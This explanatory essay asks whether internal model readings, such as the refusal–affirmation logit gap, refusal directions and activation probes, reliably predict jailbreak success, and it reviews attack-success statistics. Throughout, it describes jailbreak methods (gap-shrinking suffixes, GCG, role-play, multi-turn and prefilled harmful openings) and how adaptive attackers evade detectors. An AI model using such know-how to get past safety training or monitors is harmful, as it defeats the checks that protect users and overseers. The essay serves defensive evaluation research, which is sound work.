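# Can Internal Model Quantities Serve as Trustworthy Security Metrics?

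## What a security metric has to predict, and what can be read inside a model

A security metric is a number used to predict how well a system will withstand attackers. One much-studied attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, is the jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Testers usually measure resistance to jailbreaks by trying many of them and counting how often they work. Some researchers propose reading a number from the model's internal computation instead, such as how much more probable a refusal is than a compliant answer before the model has written a word.

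Suppose a developer trains a new model, and it scores higher than the previous one on a security metric computed from the model's internals. The developer can conclude that the new model is harder to attack only if someone has compared such scores with the results of attacks, and that comparison has to match the developer's intended use of the metric. Software security has an older version of this problem, and analysts there can check a flaw's severity score against records of whether attackers used the flaw.

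### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next token, appends it to the text and repeats. Inside the model each token has a hidden state, a list of often thousands of numbers that researchers also call its activation. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds one contribution from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small neural network that processes the token's own state. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

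pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. This is why scores read from the output are usually margins between logits.

Developers fine-tune a chat model on example conversations so that it is likely to respond to a harmful request with the opening words of a refusal. The effect shows up in very few tokens. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) observed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that each model begins its refusals with a small set of stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". A jailbreak changes the input, and therefore the hidden states and logits, but not the trained weights.

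However, the opening words of an answer do not determine the rest. Arditi and colleagues show one answer that begins with a refusal but then gives a harmful outline. In another, the model is asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explains why it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. They therefore scored every answer separately for refusal phrases and for harmful content.

### How testers count successful attacks

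The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains an answer that counts as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break the procedure into parts. Testers start from a set of n harmful requests, the goals. An attack method τ turns each request P into a modified prompt, the model L responds, and a judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple phrase-matching rule or another language model. With one attempt per goal,

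ASR = (1/n) Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

If an attack achieves 30 of 100 goals, its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.30. Because the ASR counts goals rather than attempts, it depends on how many tries each goal gets. This is one of several faults that make the ASR an imperfect reference.

Success therefore depends on the prompt, the model, the sampling settings and the judge. The same answer may not count as a success under a different judge. Most internal scores, by contrast, can be computed once the model has processed the prompt, before it produces an answer.

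### What researchers read from the inside

The simplest readings are margins at the output. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a refusal, call the sum P, and take its log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A P of 0.5 gives 0, and a P of 0.9 gives about 2.2. They use this "refusal metric" as a proxy to filter test prompts and screen experiments without generating full answers. The logit gap, a similar measure, is the top refusal-token logit minus the top affirmative-token logit at the first position of the answer. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that takes more compute, comparing the likelihood of a complete refusal with that of a complete compliant answer.

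A second family looks for refusal in the hidden states themselves. Arditi and colleagues averaged the hidden states of a model over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = mean hidden state (harmful) − mean hidden state (harmless)

They computed such a vector for every layer and for several token positions, and kept the one whose removal best suppressed refusal. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this refusal direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. A prompt can be scored by how far its hidden state points along this direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the score.

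These interventions are strong evidence that the direction is related to refusal, and most internal readings lack evidence this strong. But there is more than one such direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals as well as requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet pushing the hidden states along any of them raised refusals in nearly the same way, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. Although the choice of direction therefore matters little for steering a model, it does matter for measurement, because a prompt's position along one direction is a poor predictor of its position along another that is nearly perpendicular.

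Instead of taking a simple average, a probe learns from labelled examples. It is a small classifier that turns a model's hidden states into a score, say for harmfulness, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash model on the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The paper also reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and that its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

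In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) test a more recent probe, which scores every token as the model reads and writes. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, and it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that monitored the text. When they replayed attacks on the underlying model and counted every flagged attack as blocked, the estimated attack success rate (ASR) fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Many internal scores lack this kind of evidence about outcomes, but a replay gives attackers no chance to adjust to the probe.

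Other scores come from attention, such as how much the prompt's last token attends to the developer's instructions at the start. Some are based on gradients, which training algorithms use to update a model's weights. Others use the geometry of hidden states, that is, where a prompt lies relative to other prompts. One geometric detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious, and records at each layer how the two kinds are interleaved among the new prompt's neighbours.

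Internal scores are appealing partly because they take little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a linear probe across all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible next to the model's own computation. The scores are also continuous, so they could in principle distinguish a model that barely refused from one that refused by a wide margin, whereas a single judged answer yields only a 0 or a 1. Many are available before anyone has run an attack, which would let a developer track them at every stage of training. However, a score computed without attacks contains no information about whether it predicts their results.

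### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

A developer might use an internal score to support quite different claims. One is that a particular prompt will succeed against a particular model. Testing this requires many prompts with known outcomes on the same model, and a check that the score separates the successes from the failures.

A claim that one model is weaker than another needs evidence from many models. Ten thousand prompts run on one model count as a single data point for this claim, and a correlation over three or four models is weak evidence. A score can also order prompts perfectly within each model and still mislead when used to compare models, because nothing in the training of a language model forces two models to share a scale. Suppose model A has margins spread evenly between 2 and 6, and attacks succeed whenever the margin is below 3. Model B has margins spread evenly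 between 5 and 9, and attacks succeed whenever the margin is below 7. The margin predicts every outcome within each model, yet B, with the larger average margin, fails on half the prompts, while A fails on only a quarter.

The most demanding claim is that a model is safe enough to release. Supporting it requires an absolute level as well as a ranking, and a judgment about how much failure is tolerable. The claim also covers attacks that do not exist yet, from people who may know about the metric. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction for attack success rates. Saying that these attacks succeeded more often describes an experiment, while extending that result to attacks nobody ran is an inference. Calling a system safer is an evaluation, which also requires the measured quantity to be a good indicator of safety.

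### From a concept to a number

Measurement theory can help keep these steps separate. Social scientists developed it for things that can't be measured directly, such as ideology or media bias. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to generative AI in four levels. The first is the background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a word. The second is an explicit definition that narrows the concept, the third is an instrument that implements the definition, and the fourth is the measurements the instrument produces.

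For jailbreaks, the background concept might be "robustness". A definition might be the probability that an attacker, using stated methods and a stated number of tries, gets an answer that breaks a stated policy, for a request drawn from a stated set of goals. The instrument is the prompts, the attack code and the judge, and the measurement is a figure such as 0.30. With an internal score, researchers can easily skip the definition and go straight from "robustness" to code that subtracts two logits. Wallach and colleagues find that much of machine learning evaluation also skips this step, which leaves it unclear what is being measured. They add that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes.

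The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made the underlying point in 1955, in a passage that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes: construct validation comes into play "whenever a test is to be interpreted as a measure of some attribute" that nobody can measure directly. For internal safety scores, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, distinguish three kinds of validity:

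- Construct validity is evidence that a score measures the property it is named after. A harmfulness score should rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.
- Outcome validity is evidence that the score predicts the event one cares about, here a successful attack on a named model as decided by a named judge. An older term, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses for benchmarks, is predictive criterion validity.
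- Decision validity is evidence that a chosen threshold keeps its error rates in use.

Construct validity does not guarantee outcome validity, as a score based on the refusal direction shows. On ordinary prompts, the score is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, but attackers can lower it by rewriting the harmful requests. Yu and colleagues took the successful jailbreaks from four attack methods on three models and compared the hidden states before and after the rewriting. On average, the attacks had moved the hidden states against the refusal direction, far more than chance would explain. When the researchers restored the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful prompts, the attacks lost most of their success.

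If successful attacks work by lowering the score, then the dangerous prompts among rewritten harmful ones are those with low scores, and a filter that blocks high scores will mostly stop attacks that would have failed anyway. Luo and colleagues found such a reversal when they compared several internal scores with models' actual answers. Inverting the score does not fix the filter, because ordinary harmless questions score lowest and would be flagged first.

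Whether this happens depends on which quantity is measured. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work reporting that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in the hidden states, and that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. A score based on refusal may therefore drop under an attack that leaves a score based on harmfulness intact. Even a good detector's success rate depends on what it is supposed to catch. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes one that wrongly flagged 1% of benign inputs and caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts.

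### A thousand prompts, twenty successes

A small invented example illustrates the usual statistics. Attackers send 1,000 prompts to a model and 20 of them succeed, so the base rate (the share of all cases in which the event occurs) is 2%. An internal score sorts the prompts into three bands of predicted danger.

| Score | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 98 |
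| Middle | 3 | 196 |
| Low | 1 | 686 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

Suppose the developer raises an alarm for every high score. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of successes that set off the alarm (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of failures that do not (882 of 980, or 90%). The remaining 10% is the false positive rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (16 of 114, or 14%). If the developer also raises the alarm for middle scores, sensitivity rises to 95%, but precision falls to 6%.

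AUROC summarises the ranking without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn success scores above a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting one half. The 20 successes and 980 failures form 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs. The success scores higher in 16,170 of them and ties in 2,842, so the AUROC is (16,170 + 1,421) / 19,600, or about 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means successes tend to score lower than failures.

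Now keep the score exactly as it is and change only how often attacks succeed. If 500 of the 1,000 prompts succeeded, the alarm on high scores would be right 400 times out of 450, a precision of 89%. If 10 in 10,000 succeeded, it would be right 8 times out of 1,007, which is under 1%. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are the same in every version. With base rate π, the relation is

precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

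Real detectors behave the same way. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that examine AI agents' tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken over. These detectors don't use internal quantities, but the same arithmetic applies. One had an AUROC of 0.879, a sensitivity of 0.771 and a false positive rate of 0.192. With 2% of sessions attacked, it would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, and about 7.6% of them would be correct. Precision was 11.7% when all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were deliberately confusing. In the eleven earlier evaluations that the three researchers audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, so any precision reported there would be much higher than in use. When attacks are rare, a detector needs a very low false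 positive rate. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with one benign interaction in 1,000 has a precision of 47.4% when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack.

Calibration is a separate property, meaning that a score can be read as a probability, so that about 14% of all prompts with a score of 0.14 succeed. In the invented case, the calibrated scores would be 0.14 for the high band, 0.015 for the middle band and 0.0015 for the low band. Labelling the bands 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 instead would leave the AUROC unchanged but make every score wrong as a probability. Softmax readings are easy to mistake for calibrated scores because they are already probabilities, but they are probabilities of the next token. A 90% chance that the answer opens with "I cannot" therefore doesn't mean that the attack has a 90%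 chance of failing.

Calibration can also mean setting a threshold on sample data so that it yields a chosen false positive rate. Decision validity depends on this step. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read model internals, on four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of benign instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. MTK, the detector with the bank of reference prompts, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the benign ones, depending on the model.

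Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% but exposed another weakness. Against one family of attacks on Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks. The two figures are compatible. If every attack scores above 92% of benign prompts and below the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of benign prompts catches no attacks. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families, although average AUROCs reached 0.962. These detection rates also include attack prompts that would have failed anyway, so they are weak evidence of how much harm the detectors prevent.

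Tehabsim and colleagues used published jailbreaks whose creators had not tried to avoid the detectors. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence or the metric and changes the attack to evade it, can make a threshold fail more often. Abbasi and colleagues found that their agent detector relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, and an attacker writes part of that text. Padding the planted text cut the detector's sensitivity from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not test whether the padded attacks would still have hijacked the agent.

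## The gap between refusing and complying at the first word

The refusal–affirmation logit gap is one of the simplest internal scores, since it needs only one pass through the model and one subtraction. Li and Liu (2025), then at the security company Palo Alto Networks, introduced it in *Logit-Gap Steering* as a guide for attackers. They reasoned that if a large gap keeps a model refusing, text that shrinks the gap should get it to comply. They released the paper in June 2025 and revised it during 2026, and NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it. Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, Unit 42, also recommends the gap to defenders as a "quantifiable metric" for the safety of deployed models.

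An attacker can benefit from a noisy gap as long as it helps find better attack text for one model, but a developer comparing two models needs evidence that their gaps are on the same scale.

### Two word lists and a subtraction

Li and Liu gave models harmful, harmless and neutral prompts, collected the first tokens of the answers, and compiled two lists from them by hand. The affirmative list has eight entries, among them "Sure", "Certainly" and "Here". The refusal list has about two dozen. Some are unmistakable, such as "Sorry" and "unable", while others, such as "However" and "No", could also open a helpful answer. With z for the logits at the first position of the answer, the gap is

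Δ₀ = max z(refusal tokens) − max z(affirmative tokens)

Only the highest-scoring token on each list counts, so adding an unlikely synonym doesn't change the gap, but leaving out the top token can change it by many logits.

Suppose an attacker adds text to the prompt, and the gap changes from Δ₀ to Δ₁. The attack closes the gap if Δ₁ ≤ 0, which means the added text has lowered the gap by at least Δ₀. Li and Liu define a successful text by this condition. The condition covers only two tokens, so even when it holds, the answer may open with a token on neither list, or a judge may count the attack as failed.

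To probe a model, the researchers automatically choose short, ordinary-looking text that shrinks the gap between refusing and complying at the first word. They append this text to harmful requests and count how often the model complies.

### Chat training widens the gap

Li and Liu used AdvBench, a common test set of 520 harmful requests, and small models from three open families: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In each family they compared a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with its aligned version, which the developer has trained to chat and to refuse.

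| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 |
| gemma-2-2b | +2.4 | +14.8 |

The aligned model had the wider gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests, depending on the family. Refusals started at the first token on 92% to 99% of them, so the first position is a reasonable place to look for an ordinary refusal.

These results are good evidence of construct validity. If the gap reflects a trained tendency to refuse, it should grow when developers train that tendency, and it does on nearly every request. It is less clear how much of the growth comes from safety training, because chat training also teaches a model to respond as an assistant, whereas a base model may simply continue a harmful request as document text. Li and Liu call the widening an empirical regularity and give an informal argument for it, which they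 say is not a proof.

The 2025 version of the paper relied on weaker evidence. It showed that refusal tokens had higher logits after harmful requests than after a neutral greeting. But if the affirmative logits rose by the same amount, refusal became no more likely relative to agreement. The comparison of base and aligned models avoids this problem because it uses the gap between refusal and affirmative logits.

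Another experiment links the gap to the refusal direction, the vector that Arditi and colleagues found in the hidden states. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, text chosen to shrink the gap lowered the hidden states' position along such a direction by 1.96 on average, compared with 0.77 for random text. Li and Liu then removed the direction without adding any text, and attack success rose from 2% to 11% on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 0% to 60% on the 7-billion-parameter one. With the direction left in place and the gap-shrinking text added, attack success was 25% and 52%. The two quantities are therefore related but not interchangeable, and Li and Liu infer that the added text weakens refusal and also pushes the model towards agreeing.

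### Converting gaps to odds

The median gap for Qwen2.5-0.5B is 1.5, which under the softmax function makes the top refusal token e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as the top affirmative token. For Llama-3.2-1B, the median gap is 12.7 and the ratio is e^12.7, or about 330,000. These ratios compare the probabilities of two first tokens, not the odds of resisting an attack, so they don't show that the Llama model is enormously safer.

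Li and Liu tried eight texts on every request and counted the attack as successful if any of them led to an answer that a judge model rated both compliant and on topic. The attack succeeded on 95.2% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B and 91.4% of requests to Llama-3.2-1B. These rates differ by less than four percentage points, even though the odds differ by a factor of about 73,000. Llama, which has the larger gap, was slightly harder to attack, but its gap of 12.7 was no indication that the attack would succeed on about nine requests in ten.

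Li and Liu do not make this comparison, and they warn against comparing gap sizes across tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, which differ between model families. Eight tries also push both success rates towards 100%. When each of the eight texts was used alone, the average success rate was about 54% on the Qwen model and 39% on the Llama model, a clearer difference in the direction the gap would predict.

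The gap also doesn't measure how far an attacker's words can move the logits. In one of Li and Liu's tests, a single well-chosen token lowered the gap by an average of 4.8 logits on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 on Llama-3.2-1B. Some robustness scores for image classifiers divide the margin by this kind of sensitivity, but doing so here would only widen the difference between the two models' scores.

### The size of the gap depends on the word lists

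In response to reviewers, Li and Liu recomputed the gap on 100 AdvBench requests with different word lists. Adding synonyms left every gap unchanged, because the original lists already contained the tokens with the highest logits. They also tried lists of only three words each, and a version that standardised the space before each word. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and the two can have quite different logits.

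| Word lists | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | gemma-2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| Minimal | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Leading spaces standardised | 0.9 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

The figures are mean gaps, and each version of the lists puts the three models in a different order. Llama-3.2-1B is in the middle with the original lists, has the smallest gap with the minimal lists, and has the largest once the leading spaces are standardised. With the minimal lists, odds of 330,000 to 1 for refusal become odds slightly in favour of agreeing, for the same model and requests. Even with the original lists, Qwen2.5-0.5B has a mean gap of 4.4 here (odds of 81 to 1), against a median of 1.5 (4.5 to 1) on the full set. A few requests with large gaps could raise the mean that much, and the smaller sample may also contribute.

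The choice of words also affects comparisons between requests within one model. Across requests, the rank correlation between the original gaps and the minimal ones was 0.85 for Qwen, 0.82 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma. Standardising the leading spaces gave correlations of 0.64, 0.73 and 0.48. At 0.48, two reasonable ways of computing the gap often disagree about which of two requests is closer to getting an answer. Li and Liu conclude that the gap is a within-model diagnostic and that anyone who reports it should list the exact tokens.

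The paper gives opposite answers about which model family has the wider refusal–affirmation gap. According to its discussion and an appendix, Qwen models have markedly larger gaps than Llama models, whose gaps stay between 2 and 4 logits. But its comparison of base and aligned models reports a gap of 1.5 for the Qwen model and 12.7 for the Llama model. The appendix covers more and larger models, but it also uses different tokens: "I'm sorry" for refusal, and the highest-scoring token from the attack texts for agreement. The paper uses the same name for both measurements.

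With the original lists, the order of the mean gaps matches the order of difficulty. The eight-try success rate falls from 95.2% on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 91.4% on Llama-3.2-1B and 62.7% on gemma-2b. However, three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and neither of the other two versions of the lists produces it.

Comparing models within a family avoids the tokenizer problem and gives somewhat more support for the gap as a metric. Li and Liu found that models with more layers generally have larger gaps. Larger models were also often harder to attack. In the Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate fell from 95% at 0.5 billion parameters to 83% at 7 billion and 38% at 72 billion. But the researchers had chosen the attack texts using the smallest model in the family, so the attacks may have failed more often on larger models partly because the texts were not chosen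 for them. In the newer Qwen3 family, the success rate stayed above 90% from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

### Does closing the gap make attacks work?

The main evidence that the gap predicts attack success is a comparison of four kinds of added text on three small models. Li and Liu tested a stock agreeable phrase, random characters, text from an older automated attack called GCG, and their own gap-shrinking text, and measured the gap that remained after each addition. On all three models, the kinds of text that left the smallest median gap also had the highest success rates.

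The 2025 version concluded that gap-closing power was the main driver of reliable jailbreaks. The revised version calls the result an internal consistency check. Li and Liu had chosen their texts to close the gap, so the group they expected to succeed most often was guaranteed to have a low remaining gap. They say that separating the gap from other explanations, such as text length, would require attacks optimised for an unrelated goal.

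They reply to the charge of circularity that the pattern also holds for texts that nobody chose to close the gap. This answers part of the objection, since random characters are a fair control. But a stock agreeable phrase makes an agreeable opening more likely, and GCG searches for text that has this effect, which is nearly the same goal as closing the gap. That leaves four points per model, only one of which comes from a text unrelated to agreement. They also measured the remaining gap with yet another pair of tokens, such as "I'm sorry" and "Absolutely".

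The larger experiment, on 13 models, gave less favourable results. On a single try, the gap-shrinking texts succeeded on an average of 31.0% of AdvBench requests. GCG texts combined with a stock phrase also reached 31.0%, and random characters with the same phrase reached 31.7%. Choosing text for its effect on the gap was therefore no better on average than choosing it at random. The gap-shrinking texts did better only over eight tries, succeeding on 76.9% of requests, compared with 64.7% for GCG and 54.4% for random characters. Li and Liu attribute this advantage to variety, because their eight texts were less likely than the random ones to fail on the same requests (the average correlation between the outcomes of two texts was 0.22, compared with 0.54 for the random ones).

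This evidence is indirect. Most of the 13 models are larger than the ones used to choose the texts, and text that closes the gap on a small model may not close it on a larger one. Li and Liu measured both the remaining gap and the success rate on only three models, and they limit their claim about prediction to those three.

A smaller experiment on the same three models comes closer to isolating the effect. The researchers built some texts by picking tokens with a score based mainly on the gap, and others by picking at random from the same pool of plausible tokens.

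| Model | Extra gap reduction from the first token (logits) | Change in single-try success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.1 | +10.0 |
| gemma-2b | 3.9 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.6 | +2.0 |

The Llama model had the largest gain in attack success although its gap shrank the least, and the Qwen model gained less although its gap shrank the most, so the gain per logit of reduction was not similar across models. The table cannot show that the gap is irrelevant, because the Llama model's ten-point gain amounts to only five of 50 requests and the gap figures cover only the first added token. But it gives a developer little reason to expect that a given change in the gap will produce a predictable change in attack success.

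### Patching a model and filtering its answers

A developer who learns of an attack will usually train the model to resist it. Li and Liu tested this defense on two Qwen2.5 models. They fine-tuned each to refuse requests carrying four of the eight attack texts, mixing in harmless examples so that it would not learn to refuse everything. They held out the other four texts for testing, then reran their search on the patched models to look for new attack texts.

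| Attack success | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts used in the patch, before and after | 88% → 32% | 88% → 0% |
| Texts kept back, before and after | 83% → 63.8% | 30.5% → 1.5% |
| New texts found on the patched model | 56.2% | 0.0% |

The patch failed on the smaller model, where a fresh search restored success on more than half of the requests. On the larger model, it also stopped the texts left out of training, and the new search found nothing that worked. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from 5% to 8% on the smaller model and from 0% to 1.7% on the larger. Li and Liu point out that they tried one fine-tuning set-up and one search budget, so a more determined attacker might still break the 7-billion-parameter model.

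The test is a good example of how to check a repair because it lets the attacker respond to the repair. A developer who had tested only the texts used in the patch would have seen the attack's success rate fall by 56 points on the smaller model and might have stopped there. But the test is incomplete as a test of the gap, because it reports success rates and not the gaps of the two patched models. Without those gaps, we can't tell whether the metric would have distinguished the repair that held from the one that failed.

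Many deployed systems also have defences outside the model. Li and Liu passed the answers through Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe, and counted an attack as successful only if the filter let the answer through. The average eight-try success rate over the 13 models fell from 76.9% to 17.5%. The logit gaps did not change, because the filter reads the answer after the model has written it.

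The filter also changed which models were easiest to attack. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B was tied for the most resistant of the 13 models, with an attack success rate of 37.9%. The filter blocked few of its harmful answers, so its rate fell only to 30.4% and it became the second easiest to attack. The rate for Llama-3.2-1B fell from about 91% to 9.8%. A gap that ranked the unfiltered models perfectly would therefore have misranked the filtered systems, which are what users encounter.

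### Outsiders rarely see the logits

Anyone can compute the gap for a model with downloadable weights, and developers can compute it for their own models. Outside evaluators usually can't compute it for closed models, because commercial services that return token probabilities at all tend to return only the highest few, often 20. Computing the gap requires the best token from each list, whatever its rank. When Li and Liu used only the top 20 logits, the affirmative token was visible on 8% of requests for the Qwen model, 2% for the Gemma model and none for the Llama model.

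Outsiders can instead choose attack texts on an open model and try them on a closed one. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, these texts succeeded on 5.4% of requests and a stock agreeable phrase succeeded on 4.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The low rates might mean that the model has a wide gap, that the texts transfer badly, or that other defences intervened. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without the logits.

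### A test on attacks that did not target the gap

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested a measure similar to the gap on attacks designed by other researchers. Their margin has the opposite sign, compliance minus refusal, and averages the ten highest logits from each of two longer word lists instead of taking only the highest. They ran three attacks on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests for each combination, or 720 in all. One attack builds up to the request over several turns of conversation, another places it in a fictional scenario, and the third is GCG. They used Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

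The margin, measured before the first token of the answer, separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.680, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.94 across the twelve combinations of model and attack. The two highest values, both for Llama, are based on three and five successful attacks. The three values for Qwen were 0.51, 0.54 and 0.62. A value just above 0.5 may reflect a slightly reversed relationship, because Park and colleagues oriented each of the twelve values so that a larger one means better separation.

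The averages cast more doubt on the idea that closing the gap is enough. Before the first token, the mean margin favoured compliance in all twelve combinations of model and attack, including two in which the attack succeeded on only 5% of requests. Because this margin averages over ten tokens per list, its zero point does not exactly match Li and Liu's closing condition. That difference should not affect how the attacks rank, but on two of the four models, Mistral and Qwen, the margin ranked the three attacks in exactly the reverse order of their success rates. On Mistral, it favoured compliance most under the multi-turn attack, which succeeded on 5% of requests, and least under the fictional scenario, which succeeded on 80%.

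These reversals occur within a single model, so differences between tokenizers cannot explain them. The prompt format is probably the cause, because a fictional scenario or a long friendly conversation changes which opening words are natural, whether or not the model goes on to comply. Park and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw margins across models, attacks or prompt formats. This warning is broader than the one about tokenizers because it also applies when a developer compares two attacks on one model.

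Checking only the first token can also miss the difference between refusing and complying. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models (2026)* likewise uses the first token as a stand-in for refusal, and describes this choice as a limitation. The paper compares a model's answers to requests it refused with its answers to jailbreak versions that succeeded. For most attack methods the two answers seldom began with the same word, but for a few they very often did, and the difference between refusing and complying appeared only later in the answer.

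## The same margin measured throughout the answer

Measuring the margin only at the first token fails when a refusal and a harmful answer begin the same way. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* describes two such cases. In one, a role-play prompt led the model to write a short refusal and then answer the harmful request. In the other, the prompt dictated an opening that shared its first token, "I", with "I cannot", and the harmful material came later in the answer.

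Overall, a refusal and a successful jailbreak of the same request began with the same word in only 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%). Only a few attack methods produce these matches, but an attacker who chose one of them could often defeat a first-token reading.

The first token is even less informative in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority opened with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. Because the first token is nearly always the same, it predicts little about the outcome. Changing it can still have a large effect. When the researchers forced the 8-billion-parameter model to begin with a single safety-related word,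 the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5%.

Readings taken later can also mislead. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from hidden states. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's score stayed high through most of the thinking and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, so a reading taken halfway would have wrongly predicted refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) locates the turning point by regenerating the rest of the response ten times from the end of each sentence.

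There is also good evidence for early readings. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained a classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. On seven chat models, it predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. But it predicted only whether a model refuses when it always picks its most probable token. With very random sampling, the models gave at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries on 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts they otherwise refused. A non-refusal is not necessarily harmful, so these figures do not show how well the classifier would predict successful attacks.

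### Safety training and the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why the opening matters so much. The researchers compared a chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The two models differed mostly over the first few tokens. Making the base version of Llama-2-7B begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, without any safety training. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, chat models that had almost never complied did so more than half the time.

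They called this pattern shallow safety alignment and proposed training models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which standard training produces only weak updates at later positions, so the model continues a harmful opening much as the base model would.

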